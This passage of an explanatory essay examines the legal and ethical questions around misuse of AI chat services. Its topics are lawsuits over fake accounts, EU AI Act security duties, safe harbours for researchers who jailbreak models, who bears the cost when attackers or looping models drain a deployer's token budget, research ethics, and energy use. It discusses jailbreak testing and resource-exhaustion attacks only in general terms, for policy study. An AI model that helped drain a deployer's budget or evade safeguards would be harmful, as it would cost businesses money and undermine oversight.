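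Microsoft has since used similar claims against people accused of opening false accounts. Internet Cases (2026) describes a May 2026 suit over more than 580 fraudulent accounts, which the defendants allegedly used to obtain certificates that make malware look trustworthy. This time Microsoft also claimed breach of contract. Someone who opens an account accepts its terms, even under a false name, which a thief using another customer's key does not do. A provider that finds a network of false accounts like the one Anthropic described could therefore sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone broke in.

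### What the EU AI Act requires of companies

Computer-misuse laws apply to the person who attacks a system, while the EU AI Act regulates the companies that supply and use it. Two of the Act's articles concern security.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be accurate, robust and secure. They must withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit weaknesses to change their behaviour or performance, including with inputs designed to make a model fail. This arguably covers an attack that slows a hiring system to a halt, although the article doesn't mention wasted computation. Article 15 was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.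 Article 15 doesn't apply to the furniture shop's assistant, because answering questions about sofas isn't a high-risk use.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chat assistants. Their providers must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks to the public, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

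A provider that neglects its safeguards could therefore owe money to the EU, but the Act doesn't entitle the shop to a refund. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The shop has to rely on its contract and its own country's ordinary law.

### Protection for people who test models

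Like attackers, researchers who test a safeguard try to jailbreak the model, may open several accounts, and break terms of service that forbid these things. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argues that the threat of being sued or banned discourages useful research. It says that a company could use the CFAA and the DMCA against a tester, but acknowledges that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on models.

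The paper asks companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing what they find. The technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing. The second may be more valuable to many researchers, because losing an account stops their work immediately, while a lawsuit is unlikely.

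*Van Buren* already reduced the legal risk. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* welcomed the ruling because a researcher with legitimate access no longer commits a federal crime merely by using it in a way the owner dislikes. In 2022 the US Justice Department also told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind private companies, and it defines such research in terms of security flaws, so a study of whether a chatbot gives biased advice might not qualify.

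Researchers have had less success with copyright law. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused their request for an exemption from the DMCA's ban on circumvention, which they wanted in order to test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban. If the Office is right, a typical jailbreak test may not need an exemption, but researchers still have reason to want one because Microsoft's complaint against Storm-2139 includes a DMCA claim.

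*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that a company's promise can protect researchers only from civil claims by that company, not from prosecution. The paper therefore recommends that governments publish clear guidelines, and safe harbours where appropriate, for testing whether models produce illegal content.

A provider cannot waive someone else's right to sue. If OpenAI allowed a researcher to jailbreak its models and the researcher did it through a furniture shop's assistant, the shop would still pay for the tokens and could still complain. The problem is worse for research on resource abuse, because the test is meant to consume computation. A careful researcher would use their own account, set a spending cap, and ask permission before testing anything that could slow the service for others.

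Providers understandably object that under a broad safe harbour, attackers would claim to be researchers. A provider sees the same prompts from both, and it can't wait for a published paper before deciding whether to block an account that is asking for help with a weapon. A promise never to suspend testers would also weaken account bans, and an imperfect filter is much less useful without them. Registering testers in advance would solve part of this, but it would let the provider choose who examines its product. An independent body could choose them instead, but it would need funding and access.

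Companies have offered researchers legal protection mostly through programmes they control. OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosure policies that promise not to take legal action against researchers who report security flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic also permits jailbreaks under its paid bounties, but only by participants it has invited or accepted, and only on targets it selects. Companies setting up a disclosure programme have had government guidance on good practice since July 15, 2026, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

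These policies were written mainly for conventional flaws, such as bugs that expose customers' data. Someone who finds that a model's refusals fail in a particular language, or that an ordinary question makes it reason for an hour at a customer's expense, may not know whether the promise covers them until they have reported it.

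## Who ought to bear the cost?

Most contracts make the account holder pay for a model's computation, but that doesn't settle who ought to pay. A visitor who uses up the furniture shop's budget sent the requests, but the shop opened its assistant to the public and the provider let the work continue. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, connects AI agents with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each can blame someone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that tracing a harm to a particular design choice can be difficult, especially since companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk.

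### The user's choice

The argument for holding the user responsible is that people should answer for what they freely choose to do, and the user chose to send the request. This settles the case of the script that translates novels, because its owner knew that the requests would be long and that someone else was paying for them.

In other cases the argument also requires that the user could roughly foresee the cost, which users often can't. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code in mid-2026. He had typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 model calls. Each prompt used an average of 2.9 million tokens, and the model's output made up about 0.4% of the total. Hausfather learned the scale of his use only by studying his complete logs.

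Other users may not have complete logs, and a visitor to the furniture shop's website has no record. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) points out that when a coding agent delegates work to subagents, the main record may not fully show the subagents' calls to the model.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for someone who could easily have found out or who has already seen what happens. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing fault in AI cases, would likewise judge users by what they knew or could have known about the system.

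### The provider's power to prevent the loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", also called the least-cost avoider. This is the party that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. Applied to wasted computation, the argument runs:

1. A loss should fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to do so.
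2. The provider can prevent excessive consumption most cheaply, because it trains the model, sets the quotas and runs the meter.
3. The provider should therefore bear the loss.

Whether the provider is the cheapest avoider depends on the kind of loss. Suppose runaway answers cost 10,000 shops $50 each a year, or $500,000 in total. If every shop spent $40 of staff time setting a cap, prevention would cost $400,000. If the provider could prevent the same losses with a $100,000 loop detector, it should build one. But a topic filter that stops people from using the assistant to translate novels is cheaper for the shop to set up, because the shop knows what its assistant is for.

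The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that a brokerage using a general-purpose model is probably better placed than the model's developer to prevent violations of securities law, because the brokerage has its own compliance team.

*The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) objects that this reasoning tends to pick the most visible person. A doctor who relies on medical AI may look like the cheapest avoider but have no real control over the risks built into the system. Segal would hold liable whoever can best observe, evaluate and govern those risks at scale. For runaway answers, that is usually the provider, because it can see the same fault across thousands of accounts, while a shop sees only its own bill.

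Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries from AI even when they were not at fault, partly because he thinks liability can't effectively deter consumers. The shop's visitors fit that description, since they never see a price. But his argument is about physical injuries, and a token bill is a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, for the developers of large models. Under a negligence rule, a provider that took reasonable care would owe nothing for any waste that still occurred.

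The provider earns money from wasted tokens, so it has less reason to prevent the waste if it never has to refund them. If it refunds everything, shops have little reason to set caps, and a dishonest shop could blame its own spending on an attacker.

According to Coase's theorem, parties who can bargain easily can reach the cheapest solution whoever is liable. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a steam train that sets fire to a farmer's crops. If the farmer can cheaply plant clover, which burns less easily, the two sides can agree on that whether the railway or the farmer is liable. But a small furniture shop can't renegotiate Google's terms of service, so it matters who is liable at the start.

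A missing quota doesn't make a thief any less guilty, as defenders of the provider usually point out, but this doesn't settle who should absorb the loss when the thief has disappeared. *Liability for Robots* proposes a rule for accidents that could help here, under which operators and victims pay for their own negligence and the manufacturer pays for the remaining losses.

### The deployer's open service

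A business that profits from an activity should bear its ordinary costs, and the furniture shop put its assistant online to sell sofas. It already accepts that some people will sit on the display sofas all afternoon and buy nothing. The shop also chose the language model, the thinking effort and the output cap, which affect what each request costs.

However, the shop may be unable to read or steer the model's hidden reasoning. It can see on the bill that an answer took 20,000 reasoning tokens, but not whether the model was solving a problem or repeating itself. The shop can still limit how much the model reasons. It seems fair to hold the shop responsible for consumption up to the limits it set, or could easily have set, but not for consumption caused by those limits failing.

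The provider earns money from the same tokens as the deployer, so the point about profit doesn't settle which of them should bear the cost. *Governing AI Agents* suggests considering each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. By that standard, a family shop should bear less than an international retailer with its own security team. Sharing the cost has some precedent in law. Colorado now divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes.

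### A curious user sets off a runaway answer

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how many ways there are to arrange six sofas in a room. The model gets stuck in a loop and writes 100,000 tokens, which cost the shop $4 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. The customer asked a reasonable question and could not have foreseen the result, so they owe nothing.

With an output cap of 25,000 tokens, the shop would have lost at most $1, which is a normal cost of running an assistant that needs tokens to reason. Either company could have prevented the other $3, but the provider has the weaker excuse because one loop detector could protect every shop. *Principles For Product Liability* makes the same argument about user error in general, that a company can change its design once and spare all its users the effort of being constantly careful.

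A provider could reasonably object that it sells tokens and doesn't promise useful answers. If it had to refund every answer that a customer found too long, it would face millions of disputes to judge. Loops are a narrower category that software can often recognize, so refunding those would be practical, while refunding overthinking would be much harder.

A customer who then sends the question twenty more times to amuse friends is responsible for the repeats. They may not know the price, but they know they are wasting something that belongs to the shop.

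### A rival drains a small firm's budget

A rival who floods the assistant to hurt the shop is fully to blame and should repay the shop for the full bill and any lost sales, even if the shop was careless.

If nobody can identify the rival, the shop and the provider have to divide the loss. Suppose the shop set a $500 spending cap, but delays in the provider's billing data let the attack run $2,400 over it. The shop should bear the $500 it agreed to risk when it chose the cap, and the provider should absorb the other $2,400 because only the provider could have reduced the delays. A shop that ignored the offer of a cap would have a much weaker claim.

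*Principles For Product Liability* argues that designing a product to withstand malicious users is often poor value, because an intelligent adversary can adapt to the design. This argument is convincing for safety classifiers, which attackers can study and evade, but less so for spending caps, because a cap limits spending whether or not the user is malicious. According to *Operational Agency*, a manufacturer's duty of care also includes designing against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and after the Gemini bills of 2026, providers can hardly call a drained budget unforeseeable. But a cap may take the assistant offline, and the shop will probably never recover the sales it loses during the outage.

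### A researcher tests a live service without permission

Suppose a researcher tests whether ordinary questions can make a commercial assistant reason for far too long, and uses the furniture shop's assistant without the shop's permission. The findings could help every deployer, and little such evidence exists for commercial services. But the shop pays for the experiment, and its customers may have to wait.

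In its 2025 ethics guidelines, USENIX, an association that runs a major computer-security conference, says that before testing a live service without consent, researchers should analyze the possible harm to other users and to the provider, including the cost of processor time and staff effort. They should look for alternative methods, even if they are more difficult, and scale the experiment down. It is not enough to argue that earlier researchers used the same method. If the test breaks the terms of service, the paper should explain why.

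*The Menlo Report* (2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts medical research ethics to computing. It asks researchers to consider everyone their work could harm, including people who are not its subjects. Under the report, an ethics board may waive informed consent only if the research involves minimal risk, does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and would be impracticable without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform the subjects afterwards.

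These conditions are a useful test even though the furniture shop isn't a human subject, and the researcher probably wouldn't meet them. The study doesn't need the shop's money, because the researcher could run the questions through their own account with the same provider. *The Menlo Report* also warns against targeting particular groups for convenience, and a small business with an unprotected assistant is a convenient target.

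*aiXamine* (2026), a system for evaluating models, tested commercial models through official interfaces, under the standard terms and with the built-in filters left on. This approach works for many questions, but it can't show how a particular shop has configured its assistant.

Asking for permission has drawbacks too. A provider might refuse in order to avoid bad publicity, or might fix the weakness before the test and make the service look better than it was. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. If every test needed the company's approval, the public would know less about the products with the worst problems.

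This argument is strongest when a researcher breaks a provider's rules on their own account and pays for the tokens, and much weaker when a third party pays. A researcher who needs to test the shop's own setup could agree with the owner on a spending limit and a period of several weeks, without revealing the exact day.

A researcher who causes an unexpected bill should tell the shop and reimburse it. USENIX expects researchers to take responsibility for past harm and document it, but considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how others might avoid it. Planning to apologize later therefore doesn't replace getting consent first.

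*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that security papers often handle ethics poorly because researchers don't realize whom their work might affect. For its 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix, normally based on an analysis of the people affected.

### Other users

Long jobs can slow down a shared service even when nobody is abusing it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate that long reasoning and agent requests use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones, partly because the hardware can serve fewer users at once. If 10% of requests are long and each uses k times as much energy as an ordinary one, total use relative to a service with only ordinary requests is

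0.9 + 0.1 × k

At k = 11, the total doubles.

Flat-fee subscriptions create a problem that Garrett Hardin described in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Each herder on a shared pasture gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from grazing, so everyone adds too many. A subscriber gets the full benefit of an extra job, while everyone shares the delay it causes and may also share the cost. If ten of 1,000 subscribers each use $2,000 more computation than their fee covers, the other 990 would have to pay about $20 each to make up the difference.

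Those ten subscribers can fairly reply that they used what the provider sold them. If they stayed within the plan's limits, the provider is responsible for setting the limits badly. Subscribers who shared logins or resold access can't make that argument.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage shared resources for generations with clear rules, monitoring and penalties that increase for repeat offenders. Usage limits and account warnings resemble these rules and penalties. But in the communities Ostrom studied, most people subject to the rules could help change them, while a chat subscriber can usually only accept a new limit or cancel.

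Other people's misuse also burdens the honest users whom a classifier blocks, and it burdens toxicologists much more than most. A provider that deliberately sets a wide safety margin knows in advance that it will block some honest users. It can argue that a missed weapons request might harm far more people. That may justify the margin, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole burden on those it blocks. The provider could at least tell them about the block, not charge for it, and offer vetted professionals another way to get access.

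### People whose prompts companies keep

Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot which sofa would suit her father, who has a spinal injury. She may not know that another company runs the model and might keep her question for safety review. Her father hasn't agreed to have his injury disclosed or recorded.

*The Menlo Report* says that records identifying people pose a risk for as long as they exist. It advises researchers to destroy them after a reasonable period or keep protecting them, and says that consent to one research purpose doesn't cover another. These rules are for research, but a leaked prompt could embarrass the father just as much if a company had kept it for safety purposes.

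Providers have a serious reason to keep some records of conversations, since they can detect certain attacks only by comparing many of them. They also can't let everyone opt out, because attackers would opt out too. A fair compromise would be to keep records briefly, limit who can read them and use them only for safety. A shop that uses the model should tell visitors about the records before they type, because most visitors will never read the provider's terms.

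### Energy and water

A chat model's demand for electricity and water can burden people who never use it. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the supporting processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and overhead such as cooling used about 0.02 Wh each. The total excludes training, external networks and users' own devices.

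More recent estimates show how much the task matters. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count roughly the same equipment. The adjusted values include servers and cooling but leave out training, hardware manufacturing and, in most cases, idle machines.

| Task | Energy | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short chat answer** | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | Seven estimates |
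| **Answer with reasoning** | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | Ten estimates, nine from one modelling study |
| **Task for a coding agent** | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | Hausfather's logs |

The value for short answers is fairly reliable. Oviedo and colleagues calculated a similar median of 0.31 Wh for large, efficient services. The value for agents is much less certain, because it comes from one heavy user and depends on an assumption about the energy needed to reread stored text, which no provider discloses.

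Google's median is also of little use for judging unusually large requests. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one uses 24 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, although the large prompt uses about half the energy. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to describe a typical user, and they acknowledge that small groups of prompts can use a disproportionate amount of energy.

Google's water figure, 0.26 millilitres or about five drops, covers only cooling at the data centre. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that researchers object to leaving out the water used by power plants. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) assumes 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour for power generation. At that rate, generating 0.24 Wh would use another 0.31 millilitres, for a total of about 11 drops. The true amount depends on the power plants, and the harm depends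 on whether water is scarce near them and the data centres.

No public measurement shows how much electricity goes to resource abuse. Multiplying the number of abusive requests by 0.24 Wh would be misleading, because requests designed to waste computation aren't typical. Applying Hausfather's 150 Wh would assume that attackers use models as he does. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 31% of it in AI-optimized servers, but that total doesn't separate abuse from ordinary work.

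Users have some responsibility for this consumption, but much less control over it than the companies. Hausfather estimates that smaller models need five to seven times less energy per token, so it makes sense to use them for simple tasks. But he doubts that the total would fall noticeably if a few heavy users cut back. Google cut the energy for its median prompt 33-fold in a year, but greater efficiency can encourage people to use more. Hausfather calculates that running his own work on largely clean electricity would cut its carbon footprint by about 90%. The furniture shop can choose a smaller model for questions about sofas, but it can't choose which power plants supply the data centre.
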